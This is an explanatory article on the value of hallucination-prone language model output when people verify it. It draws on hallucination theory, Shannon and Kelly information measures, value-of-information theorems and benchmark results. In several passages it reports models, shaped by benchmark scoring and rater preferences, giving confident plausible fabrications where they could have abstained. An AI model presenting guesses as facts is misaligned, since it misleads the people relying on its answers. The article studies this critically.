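# Whether error-prone language model output is worth having when people check and correct it

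## Generated answers, their errors and the person who checks them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the words so far. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents, write code and summarise text. The output is often right, but it sometimes contains errors that read much like the correct parts, so anyone who means to rely on it has to decide how much to check.

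Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of a computer scientist who is respected in the field but not famous. The answer is a paragraph with ten factual claims, including the person's employer, research area, date of birth and doctoral dissertation title. Eight of the claims are true, but the date of birth and the dissertation title are false. Both appear without a qualifier such as "probably", and the false title sounds like a dissertation this person could well have written.

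The model is the generator, and the checker is the person who tests the answer and decides what to keep, correct or discard. The eight true claims are signal if the reader can use them, and the two false ones are noise, as irrelevant padding would be. Both errors are also hallucinations, meaning plausible statements by a model that are false or have no basis in its sources. Answering "date of birth unknown to me" would have been an abstention, which leaves the reader without a fact but doesn't give them a false one. Verification cost is the time, money or attention needed to find out whether a claim is right. Checking the dissertation may take a minute with a library catalogue, while checking the birthday of someone who never made it public could take an afternoon.

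In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave an invented title and the wrong year, and one placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, four years late.

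### Why the errors look like the facts

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it assigns high probability to sequences resembling that text. Grammar, the tone of a biography and the usual format of a thesis title recur constantly in the text, but a given person's thesis title may occur once or never. The model therefore nearly always gets the form right but gets the fact right only some of the time. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, Cook calls the output "plausible by construction" and gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of Illinois, might wrongly answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle.

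Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound. They begin with a task that is easier than writing: sort candidate statements into valid and invalid, where half of the candidates are true statements from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion, since one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. If the labels are often wrong, the model's own writing must often be wrong too:

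$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err$_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of candidates that the sorting mislabels, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous candidates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their frequency in the training text. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because every person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Ordinary training also keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the sorting error, and if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no method can tell the true date from the false ones.

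A related theorem gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, equal to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, a base model (one fresh from its first training on raw text) should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proofs assume error-free training text, but real text contains errors.

Hallucination is still not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be a poor imitation of the training text, which a base model is trained to imitate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. That proof counts any departure from the correct answer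 as a hallucination, so abstaining would presumably count as one, and both results can be true. Some errors also do not come from missing facts. In ten trials the same open model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a sibling model that spells the word out before answering got the count right.

After the first stage, developers train the model further, partly to remove errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues blame the confident errors that remain on the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers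 in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model that is 80 percent sure averages minus one point by answering (0.8 minus 1.8), so it does better to abstain. Answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 90 percent sure.

Human preferences have the same effect. Much of the later training rewards answers that human raters prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Models do carry some usable information about their own uncertainty, but the biography's wording gives the reader none of it. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work in which larger models gave reasonably accurate confidence estimates on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

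*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before they have checked a single step. This works tolerably well on human authors because people with poor mathematical intuition tend to produce proofs with visible blemishes. Checkers lose this tool with generated proofs, which can look flawless and still contain a blunder such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. The programming forum Stack Overflow had the same problem within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Users posted thousands of wrong generated answers, and because these had the right style, experts had to vet them before anyone could remove them. The forum banned generated answers within a week, according to Normal Tech's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*.

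### Net information and net value

Is the ten-claim biography worth having? That could mean either of two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Net information is how much closer to the truth the reader's beliefs are after reading and checking the answer than they were before. It can't be measured by counting true and false claims, because it also depends on what the reader already believed. A reader who already knew the eight true facts gains nothing from them, and one who had no idea about the dissertation but now firmly believes in a false title has moved further from the truth on that point. Net information can also be negative overall. In an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people answered 27 percent of questions correctly without a model and 9 percent with it. The researchers had chosen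 the model because it was usually wrong on those questions.

Net value is the benefit of the correct content that the reader uses, minus the cost of checking and the damage from errors that slip through. A model of research reading by Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, supplies a convenient formula. Let a claim be right with probability p, let using a right claim be worth V, and let using a wrong one do damage D. Checking costs c and catches an error with probability q. The value of checking a claim, and using it unless the check turns up an error, is then

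$$pV - (1-p)(1-q)D - c$$

Trusting the claim unchecked is the case where q and c are both zero, and ignoring it is worth zero.

In the biography example, p is 0.8. If V is 1 and D is 2, trusting each claim is worth 0.8 minus 0.4, or 0.4. A perfect check that takes 0.1 in effort raises that to 0.7. If the same check takes 0.5, the result is 0.3, and the reader would have done better to trust the answer. If it takes 0.9, the result is −0.1, and the reader would have done better to discard the answer than to check it. Net information is the same in all three checking cases, because the reader ends up with the same eight true claims and no false ones, and only the effort differs. If an error does damage of 10 instead of 2, as it might in an obituary or a court filing, trusting each claim is worth −1.2, and even the check that takes 0.5 is well worth doing.

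The formula compares checking the answer with ignoring it, but people can often do the work without the model. Someone who could copy all ten facts from the scientist's own web page in five minutes gains little from a generated paragraph that takes ten minutes to check, however accurate it is. For some other uses, net information hardly matters. A novelist who asks for the biography of an invented scientist wants ten plausible claims, and it does no harm that they are false.

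An answer's references and length affect how hard it is to check. Sadeddine and colleagues use the term "source barrier" for the problem that an answer without references gives the reader nothing to look up. References lower this barrier but don't remove it, since the model may misrepresent the source it cites. As the list of claims grows, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time can check a smaller share of it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a probabilistic model to show that finding no errors in that smaller share is weaker evidence about the whole list.

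### Whether the checking pays

In their Normal Tech essay, written a week or so after ChatGPT appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the chatbot a bullshit generator, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. They still thought it could be extremely useful where the user can easily tell whether an answer is correct. Their example was debugging, since a bug is generally easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The programmer Simon Willison makes the same case for code in general. If a model invents a function that does not exist, the program fails when someone runs it, whereas it takes a reader with fact-checking skills to catch a false sentence in prose. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, adds that code can run without an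 error message and still do the wrong thing, and that its neat appearance tempts people to skip the testing that would reveal this.

In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a conversation at UCLA, the mathematician Terence Tao says that the amount of automation one can profitably use is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". Tao cites the long list of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. By March 2026, AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of the neglected ones with little human supervision, and mathematicians could separate the good solutions from the bad, often with software that checks a proof line by line. The transcript also describes First Proof, an experiment in which people used AI tools to attack a set of research problems and produced proofs of very mixed quality faster than anyone could assess them.

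A more pessimistic position holds that checking cancels the benefit of generated output exactly where accuracy matters most. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj puts this most clearly in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), arguing that any time a lawyer saves with AI creates a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He offers this as a hypothesis and does not tell lawyers never to use the tools. Some programmers similarly complain that reviewing generated code takes longer than writing it. Willison replies bluntly that they have under-invested in learning to read other people's code. That may be fair to programmers, who can run the code they review, but it is less helpful to someone whose only check is to read every source.

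Optimists and pessimists of this kind disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tasks in mind. Cook, a consultant who sells help with the problem, sorts tasks by how much harm an error does and how much effort validation takes. Generating an illustration is low on both, since a glance is usually enough to check it. Tao's Erdős problems come with a strict and increasingly mechanical check, while Yuvaraj's lawyers do work that is high on both. The two sides still disagree about how much valuable work is high on both, and how far better checking tools can make that work easier to validate.

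Both camps assume that somebody checks the answers, which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton business school, doubt. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without scrutiny. The Next Web reports that people in their research accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time while feeling more confident than people who worked without AI. Shaw believes that users often do this without noticing, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. If people also behave this way outside the laboratory, it doesn't matter how easy an answer is to check, because they won't check it.

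Evidence from everyday use points the same way, but it is weaker. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared several models or asked other users before acting. Most accounts didn't mention verification, which suggests that many people don't check, though some may have checked without writing about it. People can also trust a model too little. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a randomised study in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex medical cases than doctors did, whether or not the doctors could consult it. The doctors who had ChatGPT may not have trusted its correct answers enough to use them.

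## Why an unreliable source can still inform

A source that is often wrong can still leave a careful reader better informed. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), provides a way to measure how much. Shannon studied errors caused by noise on a communication channel, but the mathematics applies equally to a model's answers.

### How much a fallible answer carries

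Take a claim that is either true or false, and a reader who has no idea which. Entropy measures the reader's uncertainty in units called bits. If the reader gives one possibility probability p and the other 1 − p, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A reader's uncertainty about whether a claim is true, measured as entropy (H), is one bit at even odds and zero when the reader is certain. Suppose a reader at even odds consults a source that is right about 80 percent of such claims and errs equally often in both directions. The reader should then be 80 percent sure of each answer, which leaves an uncertainty of H(0.2), or about 0.72 bits. The 0.28 bits removed are the mutual information between the answer and the truth. This would be 0.71 bits at 95 percent accuracy and zero at 50 percent.

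A line that makes errors conveys less information than its share of correct digits suggests. Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It conveys 919 bits of information per second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong. If the line were pure noise, half the digits would still be right by chance. Subtracting errors would then give 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

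A source that gives no answer on 20 percent of the claims and is right about all the others carries 0.8 bits per claim, because the reader keeps a full bit of uncertainty about a fifth of the claims and has none about the rest. That is almost three times as much information as the 80 percent source carries, although both give the right answer equally often. If the developers made this source guess whenever it would have abstained, half the guesses would be right. Its accuracy would rise from 80 to 90 percent, but its information would fall from 0.8 bits per claim to 0.53, because the reader could no longer tell the guesses from the other answers. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised would score this change as an improvement.

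Flagging doubtful answers makes a source more informative, even when the flags are imperfect. For example, a source might answer every question, get 80 percent right, and flag half its answers as doubtful. If 95 percent of the unflagged answers and 65 percent of the flagged ones are right, each answer carries an average of 0.39 bits of information, compared with 0.28 bits without the flags.

Shannon also calculated how much information it takes to correct the errors. He imagines an observer who sees both the original and received messages and sends corrections to the receiver. If the answers are yes or no, the observer only has to identify the wrong ones, because the receiver can reverse them. This takes H(p) bits per answer, or 0.72 bits for a source that is right 80 percent of the time. A checker who removes every error therefore supplies more information than the source did.

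An unreliable source can remove more uncertainty when a question has more than two possible answers, as most questions do. If a reader wants a dissertation title and 1,024 titles seem equally likely, the initial uncertainty is ten bits. A source that is right 80 percent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other titles, removes about 7.3 bits, leaving 2.7 for the checker to resolve. The gain also depends on what the reader already believes. Someone who was 95 percent sure of a yes-or-no claim gains only about 0.06 bits from the 80 percent source, and should still think the claim is probably true if the source answers no.

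Real checkers also miss things. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, treats checking as a noisy channel in its own right. Let α be the error rate before checking and c the share of errors in a blind spot common to all the checkers. Let δ be the chance that at least one of them flags an error outside the blind spot, and ρ the chance that a flag leads to a successful repair or rejection. The error rate after one round is then

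$$\alpha_{\text{out}} = \alpha\,[\,c + (1-c)(1-\rho\delta)\,]$$

If 20 percent of a model's claims are wrong, and checkers can't detect a quarter of those errors but catch and correct 80 percent of the rest, 8 percent of the claims are still wrong. As long as the checkers never spoil a true claim, checking raises the information in a yes-or-no answer from 0.28 bits to 0.60. Adding more checkers of the same kind would catch more of the detectable errors but none of the undetectable ones, so the error rate can't go below 5 percent.

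Bits have a direct meaning in money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, describes a gambler who receives tips over a noisy private wire and can bet on them at even odds. If the tips are right 80 percent of the time, the best long-run policy is to stake 60 percent of the gambler's capital on every tip. The capital then grows by about 21 percent per bet, or 0.28 doublings, which is exactly the mutual information in bits. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a higher expected fortune but goes broke at the first wrong tip, and has only an 11 percent chance of lasting ten bets.

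### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Information is only useful for a decision if it might change the decision. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal reasoner never does worse in expectation by looking at free evidence before choosing, and does strictly better if the evidence might make the original choice look inferior. The theorem is usually credited to Good, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also had it in an unpublished note.

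Here, an "ideal" reasoner updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected utility, as Pettigrew (2024) sets out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. The evidence must also be true, and it must be exactly one item from a fixed list of possibilities that don't overlap. An error-prone language model can still provide true evidence, because the reader's evidence is that the model answered "yes", which is true whether or not "yes" is the right answer.

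Suppose an editor has to decide whether to print a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Printing it gains 20 if it is true and loses 30 if it is false, while leaving it out is worth zero (the payoffs are from an example in Whitmeyer 2023, *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*). With no further information, printing is worth 10 minus 15, or −5, on average, so she leaves the claim out. If she consults the 80 percent source, its answer is yes half the time, and printing is then worth 16 minus 6, or 10. When the answer is no, she leaves the claim out. The source is therefore worth 5 per claim on average.

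Printing is worthwhile only if she is more than 60 percent sure. A source that is right 55 percent of the time would never persuade her to print, so it would neither help nor hurt her. The idea behind the theorem is that she can always do what she would have done without the answer, and she departs from that only when her updated beliefs favour something else.

The guarantee is about averages. One in five of the claims she prints is still false, and each of those loses her 30. Pettigrew shows that even true evidence can lead to a worse outcome, using the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so the person plans to stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, they go out, because the average of 14 and 6 is 10. If it is windy, they end up 2 units worse off than if they had stayed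 in. Averaged over the three kinds of weather, though, finding out whether it is raining raises the expected payoff from 8 to about 9.3.

The statistician David Blackwell extended the result in the early 1950s to comparisons between sources. One source is at least as good as another for every decision if someone could reproduce the second source's answers by scrambling the first one's, without looking at the truth. The source that abstains on a fifth of the questions meets this condition when compared with its guessing version, because replacing each abstention with a coin toss produces the guessing version. So every ideal reader should find the abstaining version at least as useful, whatever the stakes. For the editor, the abstaining version is worth 8 per claim and the guessing version 7.5, even though the guessing version is right more often.

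The philosopher Graham Oddie proved a parallel theorem, which Pettigrew also presents, for people who just want accurate beliefs. He showed that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an ideal reasoner's beliefs. So for an ideal reasoner, free output can't have negative net information or negative net value in expectation. If generated text does harm on average, at least one of the idealising assumptions doesn't hold.

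### How an answer comes to do harm

The most obvious failure is that reading and checking the output takes time. Pettigrew handles this by subtracting the effort of consulting the source from the value of the evidence. If the editor values that effort at 6, she loses 1 per claim on average, although she ends up better informed.

Misjudging a source can make both net information and net value negative. Suppose the editor believes that her source is right 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 55. She prints whenever the answer is yes, and each time she does, her expected gain is 11 and her expected loss is 13.5, for a net of −2.5. The answer is yes half the time, so she loses an average of 1.25 per claim. She would have lost nothing by ignoring the source.

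The loss from the same mistake can be measured in bits. Suppose the gambler whose tips are right 80 percent of the time thinks they are right 99 percent of the time. Under Kelly's rule, he then stakes 98 percent of his capital on each one, and in the long run he loses about 21 percent of it per bet instead of gaining 21 percent. A reader who overtrusts a source in the same way loses information at the same rate. The reader's surprise at an answer is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. With no source, the average surprise on an even question is 1 bit. For a reader who is 99 percent sure of answers that are right 80 percent of the time, it is 1.34 bits. By this measure, the source gives that reader −0.34 bits of net information, but it would give +0.28 bits to a reader who trusted it the right amount.

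Trusting a source too little is safer in one respect than trusting it too much. Whitmeyer shows that for any reader whose beliefs move too far in response to information, there is some decision in which having the information is worse than having none, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Earlier work he cites shows that readers whose beliefs don't move far enough never do worse in expectation than they would with no information. They can miss opportunities, as the editor would if she ignored a source good enough to justify printing, but she would be no worse off than with no source.

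Readers who misjudge how much confidence an answer warrants may still do worse with a better source. Suppose the editor moves only halfway from even odds to the belief she should have. When one source's yes warrants 75 percent confidence, she moves to 62.5 percent and prints the claim, which is the right decision. A more refined source splits those yes answers equally into ones that warrant 62.5 percent confidence and ones that warrant 87.5 percent. Her confidence in the weaker ones now reaches only about 56 percent, so she leaves those claims out, although printing them would have raised her average gain. That gain drops from 5 per claim to about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct belief in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and sometimes helps. So marks of doubt are most useful to readers who interpret them correctly.

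Readers can also go wrong by taking a true answer at face value. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man has a rose, teal or ochre handkerchief in his pocket, each equally likely. If it is rose or teal he says "rose or teal", and if it is ochre he says "teal or ochre". A bet on teal wins 3 if it is right and loses 2 otherwise, so it is a bad bet at the start. A listener who takes either statement at face value will put the chance of teal at a half and think the bet is good. He will therefore always bet, and lose a third of a unit on average. Someone who knew how the man chose his words would realise that "teal or ochre" means ochre. By betting only after "rose or teal", they would gain a third of a unit on average. A generated summary could mislead readers in the same way if its facts were all true but selected with a slant.

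The theorem counts harm to other people only if the decision-maker cares about it. The 80 percent source is worth 5 per claim to the editor, but one in ten of the claims she considers is false and gets printed. If each of these does damage of 60 to the person it describes, the average damage is 6 per claim, and the editor and the people described are together worse off by 1 per claim. Counting that damage as her own would raise her loss from a false claim to 90. Printing a claim on the source's word would then be worth −2, so she would print nothing. The total damage could be even larger because, as Gutiérrez points out, readers can adopt a false statement and pass it on.

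### Whether a model can add anything to its training data

There is an objection to all this that would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. A model computes its output from its training data and the prompt, so it is hard to see how the output could contain anything that wasn't already there. Information theory has a precise version of this thought, the data-processing inequality. For any function t, the processed data t(X) cannot have more mutual information with a quantity Y than the original data X had:

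$$I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

The inequality is correct, and it is another reason a model can't work out a birthday when its training text and prompt contain no evidence about it. But the reader of a generated biography hasn't read the training text, so the biography can inform the reader even though it adds no information to the data behind it. An encyclopaedia can likewise inform people who haven't read its sources, even though it adds nothing to them.

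The objection is stronger when the reader already has the data, as when someone pastes in a long contract and asks what it says about termination. By Shannon's measure, the answer adds no information, because the contract already contains it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, argue that the measure fails here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In their example, encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who can't.

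To repair this, Xu and colleagues restrict the reader to a set 𝒱 of available prediction methods. They write H with a subscript 𝒱 for the lowest average surprise that any method in the set can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that surprise:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol ∅ stands for having no input. If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If 𝒱 contains only what a person can do by reading, decryption raises usable information from about zero to a substantial amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these results are consistent because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information in Shannon's sense.

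Usable information can be negative in a single case but not on average, because the definition allows the reader to ignore the input and assumes they use the best method available. For machine readers, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) says a negative value indicates that the model would have predicted better without the input. Human readers may also fail to use the best method available to them.

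Decryption is also a favourable example, because in the simplest form of the RSA cipher anyone can check a decrypted message by encrypting it again with the public key. But someone who wants to be sure that a contract summary omits nothing may have to reread the contract. Gutiérrez argues more generally that checking is not always easier than generating, since detecting some false claims takes the same expertise as producing the right answer.

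Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the argument about limited computing power further. They point to mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and self-play alone. They define their measure using the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the "epiplexity", or learnable structure, and the unpredicted remainder is noise to an observer with that much computing power.

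Computation can increase either the structure or the apparent noise that a reader finds. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. If the generator is secure, the string looks almost completely random to any observer with realistic computing power. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

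Models can go beyond rearranging what people already know if something reliable tests their output. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate candidates, verify them, keep the ones that pass and retrain on the results. It gives conditions under which such a loop eventually finds everything in a finite domain. One condition is that the generator keeps a reasonable chance of producing items it has not yet found. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, works with a nearly perfect verifier of formal proofs.

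An imperfect verifier can lead to what has been called a "contamination trap". If each round produces 1,000 candidates, 500 of them invalid, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of the invalid ones, five errors get through per round. They do little harm while the loop is also finding 100 new results. Once the easy results run out and a round yields only three, the errors outnumber the discoveries, even though the verifier is no worse than before.

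## Estimating how often the model is wrong

The formulas so far treat the chance that an answer is right as known. In practice the user has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can be harmful, as it was for the editor who overrated her source. Published tests provide a first estimate, but a small trial on the user's own work usually provides a better one.

### A test that subtracts wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores a wrong answer below an admission of ignorance, unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Artificial Analysis says the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, the humanities and the sciences. Each question has a short, exact answer that an expert might know, and the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson,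 Keating and colleagues (2025) say they prompt the model to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in the four grades, and N is their total, then

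$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how many of its answers are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates when the test launched in November 2025, at 26 percent, but it got only 16 percent of the questions right. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26 percent of the remaining 84 percent, or about 22 percent of all questions, more than it got right. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at the time.

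On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page around 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The net score is the number of right answers per hundred questions minus the number of wrong ones, so Fable gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per hundred. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. If Carbon got c questions right per hundred, it got 0.11 × (100 − c) wrong. Setting c − 0.11 × (100 − c) equal to 54 gives c = 65/1.11, or about 58.6, so Carbon gave about 4.6 wrong answers per hundred.

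The last three rows of the table apply the formula for net value to these counts. A right answer is worth 1, an uncaught wrong answer is worth -2, and an unanswered or partly answered question is worth 0. The user checks every answer graded right or wrong. These checks are perfect, but each one lowers the net value.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 58.6 |
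| Wrong | 22 | 4.6 |
| Partly right or unanswered | 10 | 36.8 |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong | 76% | 93% |
| Value if the user trusts every answer | 24 | 49.4 |
| Value if each check costs 0.05 | 63.5 | 55.4 |
| Value if each check costs 0.5 | 23 | 27 |

For someone who can't check the answers, Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Only about one in fourteen of its answers is wrong, compared with one in four of Fable's. Fable is the better choice for someone who can check easily, because it gives nine more right answers per hundred questions. Getting them means checking about 27 more answers, so the extra work is worthwhile only if the effort of checking one answer is less than about a third of the value of a right answer. The published net score assumes no checking and equal harm and benefit, which is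 true of few real tasks.

The Fable figures are for a product, not strictly a single model, because it is set up to pass some questions to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this happened on 9 percent of the questions for the earlier Fable 5. Anthropic has since released a successor, which its *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes as the company's most capable generally available model. Any published error rate is likely to come from a model a version or two older than the one a person is using.

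### How readily models abstain

When the test began, nearly every model guessed too much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting had 39 percent accuracy and an 81 percent hallucination rate, or about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. A year later, the best net score was 54. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, but the improvement is real because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

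Newer models don't always abstain more, though. On the old version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4 percent with Fable 5 to 67.2 percent with Fable 5.1, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so its net score didn't change. The Decoder reports a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which answers more often when it is uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50 percent, although its overall score improved.

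Google's models went in the opposite direction. In November 2025 Anthropic had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times Haiku's. By November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest on the list, at 4 percent. A developer can evidently change how readily its models guess greatly within a year, so a company's next model may not behave like its last.

The test includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, so someone who asks a question without it may well get more guesses than these figures imply. Adding the instruction to one's own prompts takes little effort, and users can run a pilot to measure whether it helps with a particular model and task.

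### What a closed-book test leaves out

These error rates come from a test whose makers tried candidate questions on leading models and used the results to keep the test hard. A person who asks a model everyday questions should expect far fewer errors than one in four.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the same five models were right every time on an average of only 85.8 percent of the families. Independent errors alone would cause roughly that drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved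 visual perception, so someone who asks only about text can expect to do better than these averages.

A model's accuracy also depends on whether it can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models from late 2025, first on questions they had to answer from memory and then on questions where they could search. Gemini 3 Pro went from 76.4 to 83.8 percent, GPT-5 from 55.8 to 77.7 and Claude 4.5 Opus from 30.6 to 73.2. The two parts of the benchmark test different things, so the gains aren't purely the effect of search. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 46 points to 11, which suggests that a ranking based on answers from memory is a poor guide for people who use models with search.

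Long documents are harder. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, sets 100 professional tasks that draw on 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for judging the answers, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2 percent of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Each task has about 13 criteria on average, so a model with an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each one would pass about a third of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so 92 percent is only a rough guide to how often the model meets a single criterion. An error rate is therefore meaningless without its unit, because the same work can be right on most points and still have something wrong in two out of three answers.

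The subject also matters. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Some tests of professional work, such as GDPval, report which of two pieces of work judges preferred rather than an error rate.

### Running a local pilot

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. A user with more modest needs might have judged the same outputs more favorably. The point of a pilot is to let users pick the tasks and decide what counts as good enough.

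A pilot can be quite small. It starts with a random sample of the kind of output the model will produce in actual use, with the same prompts, tools and settings. Failures that people remember and examples from sales demonstrations are bad samples. The user should also decide in advance what counts as an error and whether the unit is a claim or a whole document. Thirty claims from a single document give less information about the model than thirty from separate documents, because one misunderstanding can make many claims in a document wrong.

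The grading should be blind. Ideally the grader looks up the right answer before reading the model's, because a fluent wrong answer is persuasive. The grader also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or see the model's stated confidence. If the alternative is for a person to do the work, the sample should include some unlabelled human work, since people make mistakes too. When a second grader regrades part of the sample, the disagreements show how much the error rate depends on one person's judgement.

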